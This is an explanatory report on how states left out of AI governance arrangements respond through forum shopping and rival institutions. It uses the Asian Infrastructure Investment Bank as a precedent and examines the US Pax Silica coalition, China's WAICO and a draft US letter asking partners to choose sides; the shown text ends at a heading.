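# Rival governance blocs and forum shopping by states excluded from AI arrangements

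## What states are shut out of, and how they can respond

Governments try to shape the development and use of artificial intelligence through international agreements, organisations and technical standards, and no single body is in charge. Small groups of mostly rich states wrote many of the early texts, and most of the world's governments took no part. An excluded government can accept the result, help found another institution, take the matter to an existing forum that suits it better, adopt different technical standards, or join several groups at once. Political scientists studied such responses in trade, energy, arms control and public health before diplomats took up AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

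Such moves could eventually produce blocs, meaning groups of states that act together across several forums and largely avoid a rival group's institutions. But a state that joins a second organisation while staying in the first has not joined a bloc in this sense. Whether blocs form depends largely on what the excluded states were missing.

### Rules, technology and permission

Exclusion from rule-making is the easiest kind to document. The Group of Seven (G7), made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. It also hosts the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence,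 founded in 2020, whose members are mostly rich democracies, though Brazil, India, Senegal and Serbia also joined. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, finished a treaty on AI in 2024.

None of these venues is completely closed. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence noted that the OECD principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe treaty all admit supporters beyond the states that started them, but it doubted that this would bring in enough countries fast enough. A state that signs on later also accepts a text that others negotiated. The advisory body gave examples of subjects that matter to some regions but got little space on the major initiatives' agendas: access to computing power, the governance of training data, help with building AI skills, discrimination against marginalised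 groups, and AI in armed conflict.

A state may lose little by being left out of such texts. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the Council of Europe treaty and none had ratified it. The OECD and G7 texts are voluntary.

Technology is harder to go without. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes very large numbers of specialised chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the terms several times since. A country without chips can rent computing power from a foreign cloud company if that company's government allows it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, so customers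 cannot download or modify them. In July 2026, by contrast, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Kimi K3 ranked third on one performance index, behind two of Anthropic's models, and costs much less to use than the leading American models.

Downloadable Chinese models are a real alternative for a government that fears losing access to American AI, though perhaps not a permanent one. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to keep letting foreigners download their models.

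Denying states permission to train frontier AI models is so far hypothetical. Some proposals would have a small group of states license this training and refuse licences to others. That would be an exclusive club in the full sense, because it would choose its members and give its benefits only to them. A government refused a licence would lose the right to build the most capable systems, which is a greater loss than having no say in drafting the OECD's voluntary wording.

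### The 2024 count

The best-known figures on exclusion from rule-making come from the report of the UN advisory body, which checked how many of the UN's 193 members had taken part in each of seven AI initiatives from outside the United Nations. The seven were the OECD principles and the G20 principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe treaty (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). A state was not counted as taking part just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union.

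Only the seven members of the G7 were parties to all seven initiatives, while 118 states were parties to none. Another 21 states had joined one, 23 had joined two, and 24 had joined between three and six. No state outside the G7 could have joined all seven, because the sample included a G7 statement, but including that statement did not affect the count of 118. Every state in the UN's Western group had joined at least one initiative, as had all but one in the Eastern European group, but 48 of Africa's 54 states had joined none.

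These numbers are now out of date. In July 2026 China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is open to all states, and eight more followed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists all 37. Of these, 28 had belonged to none of the seven initiatives, and the other nine (Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa) had belonged to at least one. The table adds WAICO as an eighth initiative and otherwise leaves the 2024 figures unchanged.

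| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven, 2024 | Of these, signed WAICO by August 2026 | In none of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 13 | 31 |
| African | 54 | 48 | 10 | 38 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 28 | 90 |

So WAICO brought about a quarter of the uninvolved states into an AI arrangement, but 90 still belonged to none. The agreement takes effect only after three ratifications, not on signing. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it.

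Complaints about exclusion have continued since the advisory body's count. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance, even though India and the African Union had helped to shape that year's AI summit in Paris. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. But the count does not prove that any of the 118 countries were turned away. Some may never have asked to join anything, and the advisory body left out UN texts on AI, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on ethics.

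### Four terms for what states do

In this literature, a "regime" is the set of rules and institutions that states have built for one subject. The word does not refer to a government here.

Forum shopping means choosing, among existing institutions, the one most likely to give a state the outcome it wants. In trade disputes, the standard example, a country that belongs to both the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a regional trade agreement can take a complaint against a neighbour to either, or drop it. Busch (2007) argued in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* that governments also consider the precedent a ruling would set. A WTO ruling sets a precedent for all of a country's trading partners, rather than the few covered by a regional ruling. Some governments want no precedent, presumably because they might be the defendant next time.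 States therefore do not always choose the forum most likely to rule in their favour.

*Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis, 2009) also describes a sorting effect. Because WTO rules limit coercion elsewhere, the hardest trade issues tend to end up at the WTO, and states settle easier ones in other forums. No AI institution has such rules, and nothing comparable draws the hard questions about AI into one place.

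Regime shifting, a term from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, means moving an issue from one existing institution to another in order to change the rules on it. It goes further than choosing a venue for one case. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) illustrates it with patents. In the late 1970s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries and pressed for it at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote. Developing countries wanted weaker obligations for themselves, and the talks stalled. The United States and other rich countries then took the subject into the trade negotiations that created the WTO. Developing countries expected a narrow discussion of counterfeit goods, but they got a take-it-or-leave-it text, and rejecting it meant losing the tariff cuts in the wider trade deal. The resulting 1994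 agreement, TRIPS, set minimum standards for every WTO member and made them enforceable through the WTO's dispute procedure.

Competitive regime creation means founding a new institution to challenge or bypass an existing one. The International Energy Agency (IEA) was founded in 1974, after the first oil shock, and has concentrated on fossil fuels. Germany, supported by Denmark and Spain, concluded that the IEA would never do enough for renewable energy. It led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in January 2009, despite resistance from the IEA's secretariat and the United States. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference, and four years later well over 100 had signed, including the United States.

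Such moves often produce a regime complex, in which several institutions overlap on one subject and none is in overall charge. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004. Energy is one example, since the IEA and IRENA both work on it. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, applied the idea to AI in 2024. The idea fits even within the United Nations, where the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. No UN agency had a mandate covering AI as a whole.

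In *The Choice of International Institutions*, Jupille and Snidal treat changing or creating an institution as harder and riskier than using an existing one, so the founders of a new organisation usually saw no easier option.

### When dissatisfaction produces a rival

Many governments dislike an institution but do nothing about it. Morse and Keohane argue that a challenge becomes likely only when a coalition is dissatisfied with an institution's rules or practices, has failed to change them from within, and has a credible outside option. An outside option is what a state can get if it does not join, or cannot get into, a given arrangement. In their account, it is another institution, either existing or founded by the coalition, that would serve the coalition's interests. Without that option, the original institution continues as before.

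When an institution's critics can credibly threaten to go elsewhere, the likely result is reform rather than a rival institution, because the people who run the institution have good reason to give way once they believe the threat. Rivals appear when this bargaining breaks down. The members may not believe the threat, or they may believe it but a state or bureaucracy with the power to block reform does so.

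The UN's terrorism sanctions provide examples of both halves of the argument. In 2002 Sweden asked the Security Council to take three Swedish citizens off its sanctions list and was at first refused. Governments with similar worries about due process had no other forum to turn to. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that put the sanctions into effect. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear appeals. In 2011 it decided that if she recommended removing a name, only a unanimous committee could overrule her.

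The leaders of the World Health Organization (WHO) understood their critics less well. Outside health groups had tried to move a struggling vaccine programme from the WHO to the World Bank, and in 1999 the WHO announced it would shut the programme down. A year later the critics had their own vaccine alliance, GAVI, with large support from the Gates Foundation.

Founding a rival institution need not end cooperation either. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that such a challenge reduces the gains from cooperation in the short run, and that states show they are serious by accepting this loss. That can make a later accommodation between the two institutions possible.

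For AI, the hardest condition to meet is having an outside option. Whether a state has one depends largely on its power, and by that measure the 118 states in the UN count were far weaker than their number suggests. Few had the money or the technology to found an AI body that others would want to join. China, which was not one of the 118, had both. The count does not show how well China and these states could complement each other. A strong state that wants different rules could provide the institution, and states without a seat elsewhere could make up much of its membership.

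### Who gains from overlap

There are two general views of how overlapping institutions affect the balance between strong and weak states. One is that they favour strong states, which can pick their forum and bring others along. The patents case supports this view, as does the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal American-led coalition for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction. In 2002 Spanish and American forces boarded a North Korean ship carrying missiles but had to let it go, because the law of the sea gave them no basis for seizing the cargo. The United States launched the initiative with ten partners in 2003 rather than try to renegotiate the law. By late 2012 more than 100 states were taking part, though not China, Brazil, India or South Africa.

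On the other view, overlap between forums gives weaker states alternatives. Developing countries led the negotiation of the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which protected their freedom to regulate genetically modified organisms when WTO rules threatened to narrow it. States negotiated the conventions banning land mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the established forum on conventional weapons, despite opposition from the United States, China and Russia.

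These examples are largely compatible. Rich countries won on patents because they controlled access to their markets, which developing countries could not get elsewhere. The states that banned land mines needed nothing from the United States or China to write their own treaty, although they could not bind the states that stayed out. Their coalition was led by Europeans, so it was not weak either. Both situations occur in AI. Any group of governments can adopt its own principles, but those that lack chips still depend on the countries that control the supply.

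The same four questions therefore apply to every case: which states the arrangement left out, and of what; how they responded; what they gained; and whether the older forum lost members, business or authority. These losses do not always occur together. Nearly all the IEA's members joined IRENA without leaving the IEA, which became more favourable to renewable energy. WIPO kept its members but lost control over patent rules, then regained some of it when WTO negotiations stalled.

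## The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, founded after reform elsewhere was blocked

When President Xi Jinping proposed a new development bank in 2013, China already belonged to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments struggling to pay their foreign bills, and to the World Bank, which lends for development. China was under-represented in both but not excluded, since it could vote in each and had its own director on the IMF's board. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016, is still a case of competitive regime creation because it gave China a leading position that the older institutions would not.

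### Votes that lagged behind the economy

A member's votes in the IMF and the World Bank depend mostly on the capital it has subscribed, which the IMF calls a quota. Quotas are supposed to reflect each country's weight in the world economy, but they change slowly. According to *IMF Reforms* (2015), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, China had 4.00% of IMF quotas in April 2015, although it had produced 12.7% of world output in 2013. Britain and France each had 4.51%, though their economies were less than a third the size of China's, and Belgium had a bigger quota than Brazil.

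In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double total quotas and move about 6% of quota shares to emerging and developing countries. China's share would rise to 6.39%, the third largest. European countries would give up two of their seats on the 24-member board. The United States would lose little. Its quota share would fall only from 17.69% to 17.40%, and its total financial commitment would stay the same because the money for its larger quota would come out of a supplementary IMF fund.

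Part of the package was an amendment to the IMF's charter. The amendment needed approval from three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The United States held 16.75%, so the other 187 members could reach only 83.25%. By March 2015, 146 members had approved the amendment, but Congress had not. Opponents argued that the IMF could already fight crises with its supplementary fund, and they doubted that emerging economies supported the norms of the existing institutions. In 2014, the Senate's version of an aid bill for Ukraine included a provision to approve the reform, but it was removed before the bill passed.

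Congress finally approved the reform on 18 December 2015 as part of the annual spending bill. The Bretton Woods Committee (2015), which supported the reform, reported votes of 316 to 113 in the House and 65 to 33 in the Senate. The charter amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016).

The World Bank moved sooner than the IMF. In April 2010 its members agreed to raise China's voting share from 2.78% to 4.42%, which put China third behind the United States with 15.85% and Japan with 6.84%, The Hindu reported. China's share was still far smaller than its share of world output would suggest. But the reform Congress was holding up was at the IMF, which does not finance infrastructure projects, while the World Bank, which does, had already given China more votes.

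### How 21 states became 57

In October 2014, representatives of 21 Asian states met in Beijing to launch the new bank. The United States publicly opposed it and lobbied its allies to stay out, warning about the bank's governance and environmental standards. In March 2015 Britain became the first major Western country to apply. France, Germany, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Austria followed, as IBTimes UK's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* recounts, and Australia and South Korea also became founders. Japan and the United States stayed out.

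Fifty states signed the founding treaty in June 2015. The South African trade-law centre tralac listed seven others that asked for more time: Denmark, Kuwait, Malaysia, the Philippines, Poland, South Africa and Thailand. All seven signed by the end of the year, bringing the number of founders to 57. The treaty took effect on 25 December 2015, a week after the vote in Congress. The bank opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF reform took effect.

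The American campaign failed partly because countries could join the new bank without leaving any other. The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, published by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 2015, open membership to any member of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank (ADB), a regional lender founded in the 1960s. This is almost the reverse of an exclusivity condition, a rule or demand that members of one arrangement may not belong to a rival one. The United States and Japan were also eligible to join.

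Governments joined for different reasons. Western democracies said they could influence the bank better from inside. Canada applied in August 2016, after the bank had opened, and its finance minister suggested it wanted a balance between the United States and China, according to The Express Tribune's *Canada to apply to join China-backed AIIB* (2016). Developing countries gained another lender, and some may also have wanted different leadership. The political scientists Broz, Zhang and Wang studied which countries sent high-level delegations to China's 2017 summit on the Belt and Road, Xi's programme of infrastructure links across Asia and beyond. Those countries had suffered more economic hardship than others under American leadership of the world economy. Attending a summit takes less commitment than founding a bank, so this finding is only indirect evidence about the AIIB.

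### Whether blocked reform was the cause

The timing fits Morse and Keohane's conditions for a challenge. China was dissatisfied, Congress had blocked change from within, and China had the money to build an alternative. Supporters of the IMF reform in Washington similarly argued that it was better to embed China, India, Brazil and others in the IMF than to risk their setting up alternatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015). That briefing appeared in December 2015, days before the AIIB's treaty took effect.

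But the reform offered China only 6.39% of IMF quotas, while founding the AIIB gave it more than a quarter of the new bank's votes. When Congress ratified the reform, the People's Bank of China issued *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress*, in which it welcomed the end of a "protracted delay" and promised to keep working on the IMF's governance. China still went ahead with the AIIB, which opened a month later.

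The founders themselves preferred a different explanation, unmet demand for infrastructure. Natalie Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel, wrote in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (2018) that they cared more about raising money urgently than about having a new institution for its own sake. She had an insider's view, though not a neutral one.

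Latin American governments pushed for the Inter-American Development Bank in the 1950s, and Asian governments for the ADB in the 1960s, because the World Bank was not meeting their needs. The United States was at first unenthusiastic about both proposals, partly because it worried about competition with the World Bank. It came to support the first after Vice President Richard Nixon met hostility on a tour of Latin America in 1958, and the second when it wanted better standing in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. It never came to support the AIIB.

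Demand for infrastructure finance explains why borrowers were interested better than it explains why China chose to create a new bank. China could have sought to expand the Asian Development Bank, but Japan and the United States are the largest shareholders there and every president has been Japanese. China avoided both problems by founding a new bank in Beijing.

A more commercial explanation is that Chinese industry had more steel, cement and construction capacity than the home market needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)* traces the original idea for the bank to financing Xi's Belt and Road, which would have suited those firms. But the AIIB is poorly suited to exporting that surplus, because its treaty forbids it to restrict which countries borrowers buy goods and services from. Chinese firms can still win contracts in open competition,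 but the bank invested just over $4 billion in its first two years, which would have absorbed very little of the surplus.

China's wish for status is hard to separate from its grievance about votes at the older institutions, because either would explain why it founded the AIIB. An American has always led the World Bank, a European the IMF and a Japanese the ADB. The AIIB's treaty requires a president from the region, and both presidents so far, Jin Liqun and Zou Jiayi, have been Chinese.

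On this evidence, blocked reform contributed to the bank's founding but was probably not enough to cause it alone. It gave China a complaint that other governments recognised, and it weakened the US argument that countries should work through the existing institutions.

### Shares, votes and the Chinese veto

The AIIB has authorised capital of $100 billion. Members pay in $20 billion, and the other $80 billion is callable, meaning members owe it only if the bank cannot meet its debts. This promise lets the bank borrow cheaply. China subscribed $29.78 billion, according to China Daily's *Top 10 shareholders of the Asia Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), so it must pay in about $6 billion. Global Trade Review put China's share of the founders' capital at 30.34%, followed by India with 8.52%, Russia with 6.66% and Germany with 4.57%. Asian and Pacific members must together hold at least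 75% of the capital unless the members vote otherwise.

A member's votes depend only partly on its shares. Each share carries one vote, each founder gets 600 extra votes, and 12% of all votes are "basic votes" divided equally among the members. With 57 members, each had about 2,430 basic votes. China had roughly 297,800 votes from its shares, 600 as a founder and 2,430 basic votes, or 26.06% of a total of about 1,154,000. The smallest founder had over 3,000 votes before counting its shares. The formula moves some power from large members to small ones, but it left China just above 25%.

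The most important decisions need three-quarters of all votes, and the founders other than China together had 73.94%. Without China's consent, the members cannot elect a president, amend the treaty, increase the capital or change the size of the board. The board of directors needs the same share of votes to adopt major policies. The treaty requires only a simple majority of votes cast for an ordinary loan, so China cannot block one by itself, although Global Trade Review described the veto as covering investment decisions. China also cannot keep out a new member by itself, since admission takes a majority of members holding a majority of votes.

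New members dilute China's share of the votes only slightly. Even if 111 members held all of the original million shares, China's founding stake would give it about 25.5% of the votes. Only a capital increase could bring that share below a quarter, and China can veto a capital increase.

American negotiators had protected a similar veto at the World Bank. Lichtenstein notes that amending the bank's charter used to require 80% of the votes. When the United States agreed to let its share fall below 20%, the members raised the threshold to 85%, so a little over 15% was still enough to block an amendment.

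### A bank much like the others

The AIIB copied most of its structure from older development banks. It has governors from every member country, a smaller board of directors and a president, and its founding treaty draws heavily on the Asian Development Bank's. Lichtenstein, a former World Bank lawyer, argues that the familiar design helped the new bank start quickly and win investors' trust. The bank obtained the highest credit rating in 2017. It also largely aligned its lending standards with those of its peers, though Washington had warned that they might be weaker.

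The main differences are in speed and cost. The AIIB's directors do not live in Beijing, and they can delegate project approval to the president. In its early years, the AIIB took an average of seven months to move a project from concept to approval. The World Bank took more than two years from concept to first payment, though that figure covers more of the process.

By January 2026 the AIIB had financed 56 projects jointly with the World Bank and 67 with the ADB, according to its fact sheet (AIIB, 2026). Joint projects with the older development banks made up over a third of its projects.

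The AIIB now has 111 approved members, almost twice the number of founders, but the United States, Japan and Mexico are still not members. By September 2026 it had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects in 43 economies, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). It approved $10.6 billion in 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *AIIB's 2025 impact report highlights sustainable infrastructure results* (2026). Zou Jiayi, who became president in January 2026, plans to reach about $20 billion a year by 2030, according to an interview in Ren and Zhou's *AIIB to boost infrastructure connectivity via scaled-up financing* (2026). In January the target had been $17 billion.

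Canada joined the bank in 2018 and has since reduced its involvement without leaving. In June 2023 the bank's Canadian communications director, Bob Pickard, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada halted all government-led activity there the same day. The bank called the allegations baseless, welcomed Canada's review and began one of its own (AIIB, 2023). That December the Canadian government extended its review and consulted other countries (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada consulting with international partners*, 2023). According to Western Standard, the finance department has since refused to release the results of an internal review, and Canada has kept shares worth about US$159 million. The bank still listed Canada as a member in January 2026, when it had 111 members, up from 106 at the time of the freeze.

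### What the World Bank lost

The World Bank lost no members to the AIIB, but it did lose some business, at least for a time. In *Strategic Evaluations*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) say the AIIB's founding countries apparently turned away from some World Bank projects. The evidence comes from their earlier analysis of 155 countries, including 31 AIIB founders, that took at least one World Bank project between 1992 and 2019.

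The three political scientists measured how many new infrastructure projects the World Bank approved for each country each year. The founders had been getting more projects than other borrowers, but their lead fell from 1.52 projects in 2016 to 0.68 in 2017. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the two groups had not moved in parallel before 2016, so they used a statistical model to estimate how many projects the founders would have received if the AIIB had not opened. The founders received an average of 0.66 fewer projects a year than that estimate, a drop of about 22%.

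Running the model as if the AIIB had opened in 2014 showed no effect before 2016, which makes an earlier trend a less likely explanation. The drop in the number of projects was largest in 2017 and smaller in 2018. By 2019 the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The estimated fall in the value of World Bank loan commitments was also too imprecise to be sure of. The result is therefore a short-run fall in the number of projects, and it does not show that the World Bank lent the founders less money.

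The AIIB's own loans do not fully account for the fall in World Bank projects, which also appeared among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB. Some governments may have been less willing to accept the World Bank's slow procedures and policy conditions because they expected to have another lender. Closer ties with China could also have led a country both to become a founder and to take fewer World Bank projects, and the statistical model can only partly rule that out.

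Another possibility is that the United States punished the founders. The analysis of the 155 countries found only weak and mixed signs of this in American votes at the World Bank. The founders' other projects did not decline, and their loan conditions did not get tougher. A later paper, *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024), found that the American director was more likely to oppose or abstain on new projects only for founders that were closer to the United States. Such votes may have signalled displeasure, but the United States cannot defeat an ordinary World Bank loan alone.

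### From money to chips and safety rules

Some of this experience applies to AI. When a powerful state founds a new institution, its rivals' allies may join if they can keep their old memberships. In 2015 the United States had little to offer the allies it asked to stay out of the AIIB. It has more to bargain with in AI, and a draft US letter from 2026 presented partner countries with a similar choice.

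The bigger difference is that money is easier to divide and replace than chips. Two banks can split the cost of a power line, and a borrower that dislikes one bank's terms can take its next project to the other. States that pool their savings can start a bank within a few years, but they can't buy chips that nobody will sell them. Even if they obtain a small allocation, it is of little use for training a frontier model.

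Safety rules are harder still to share between rival institutions. If the World Bank rejects a dam on environmental grounds and another lender pays for it, most of the damage is local. But a dangerous AI model can harm people in every country, even if one group of states bans training it and only another group allows it. Co-financing, in which each lender funds part of a project, has no obvious equivalent for such a ban, because the ban has to cover both groups to work.

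Some AI goods are easier to share than money. Copying an open-weight model does not use it up, and more than one organisation can offer training courses for officials. The AIIB is therefore a better guide to institutions that spread AI tools and skills than to those that would control frontier development.

The AIIB had a reason to follow its rivals' standards that an AI organisation might lack. It raises money by selling bonds, so it had to satisfy investors and rating agencies that already knew how a development bank should work. An AI body funded by its member governments would not have to satisfy them, and its safety standards could stay well below those of other institutions without raising its costs.

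## Pax Silica and the American demand that partners choose

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US Commerce Department decides where the companies may sell them. Two administrations have tried to use this position to influence other governments, first by ranking countries and then by inviting some of them into a coalition.

### From three tiers to an export programme

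In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, and could double that by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and data-centre operators could exceed it if they met American security requirements.

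The middle tier included India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and some members of the European Union, such as Poland. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

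President Trump's own policy began with sales. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the department selects which packages get diplomatic help and access to federal loans and guarantees. One aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

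A government can buy such a package without joining anything. But Washington kept its main means of pressure because the repeal left older licence requirements in force for advanced chips bound for China and dozens of other countries, including Kazakhstan and the Gulf states.

### What signatories promise and receive

The State Department launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 at a Washington summit led by Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs. Its founding text is a short declaration, which Japan published together with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

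Signatories declare that they want to cooperate across the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. They also intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, and help enforce one another's rules restricting access to sensitive technologies and infrastructure. The drafters did not name China, but overcapacity and dumping are standard American complaints about Chinese industry.

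In return, signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is much weaker than a right to buy chips. The declaration has no budget, deadlines or secretariat, and no procedure for admitting or expelling members. It also has no clause about belonging to other organisations.

The more concrete benefits came later, and most are still plans. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It also hoped to attract private and sovereign-wealth investors. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

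At a second summit, on 25 June 2026, the State Department announced $50 million in foreign assistance and two projects, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Pax Pass is a platform meant to speed the movement of valuable AI goods between partners. The Foundry School trains workers and is run with Stanford University.

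In August the department invited bids for a related project, the Silicon Highway, which would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama, and process approved shipments faster. Each award could be worth up to $50 million, although the official listing put the programme's total funding at zero. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won an award or that the system was running.

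Pax Silica is only partly an exclusive club. The United States chooses whom to invite, but states outside it can still get much of what members hope for. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, attended the launch only as a guest. The Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, took part but did not sign until June.

### Three texts and three groups of signatories

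The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists seven governments that signed the declaration at the launch: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the UAE, which attended but signed later. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India joined on 20 February.

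The largest expansion came in one week in June, when Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands were among the new signatories and the European Commission signed for the European Union. Focus Taiwan (2026) counted nine new signatories, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) put the total at 24 on 26 June, and by October the reported total was 25.

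The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which has a wider group of 35 signatories. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and private investment in data centres. They also say they will explore exporting "our AI stack" together, which links the statement to the American export programme. They want to promote both open and closed models, so a government could sign and still run downloadable models.

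In November, ten of the governments that had joined by February signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration. It sets common definitions of what to protect, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations.

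| Text | Date | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 24 by late June 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and on protecting technology |
| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Pro-growth regulation, joint research, private investment |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Common definitions of what to protect, five proposed working groups |

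Five of the ten governments in the smallest group (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle tier of the 2025 chip rule. So the Trump administration looked beyond the Biden administration's list of close allies and brought in countries with money, engineers or good locations for data centres. Several of them had resented their lower rank.

None of the three texts limits the training of frontier AI. The signatories of the AI Opportunity statement favour lighter regulation, and Helberg said people should appreciate that there is "no ceiling to technology". A government left out of Pax Silica may miss out on investment and technology, but it does not lose a say in safety rules, because the coalition has not made any.

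### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a reprint of the report, quotes the letter's main demand, that signature of the Pax Silica Declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The department wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately".

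The draft was clearly aimed at China, though it did not mention the country. China had launched WAICO a month earlier, and Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June, was the only country known to have joined both. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

This would be an exclusivity condition of the kind the AIIB's founders avoided. It would also be new, since the governments that signed in December or June had accepted nothing like it. At least ten or so of the letter's intended recipients had never signed the Pax Silica Declaration. They had signed only the AI Opportunity statement, which commits them symbolically to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*).

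The drafters also did not define a "duplicative" initiative or say who would decide that its expectations conflicted with America's. Washington could therefore apply the condition to one country and not to another. A government that wanted to stay in both organisations could reply that a body for training and development does not duplicate a coalition on supply chains.

It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter, rewrote it or dropped it. The draft was undated, Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether it might change first, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, a Russian-language article from September, described Kazakhstan as reportedly under pressure to choose, but that may only reflect the Reuters story. In late October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both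 the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still described the country as a member of both. Published accounts of the San Francisco Declaration do not mention a ban on rival memberships. If the department adopted the condition, it had not visibly enforced it against Kazakhstan, the one country to which it clearly applied.

### The American case

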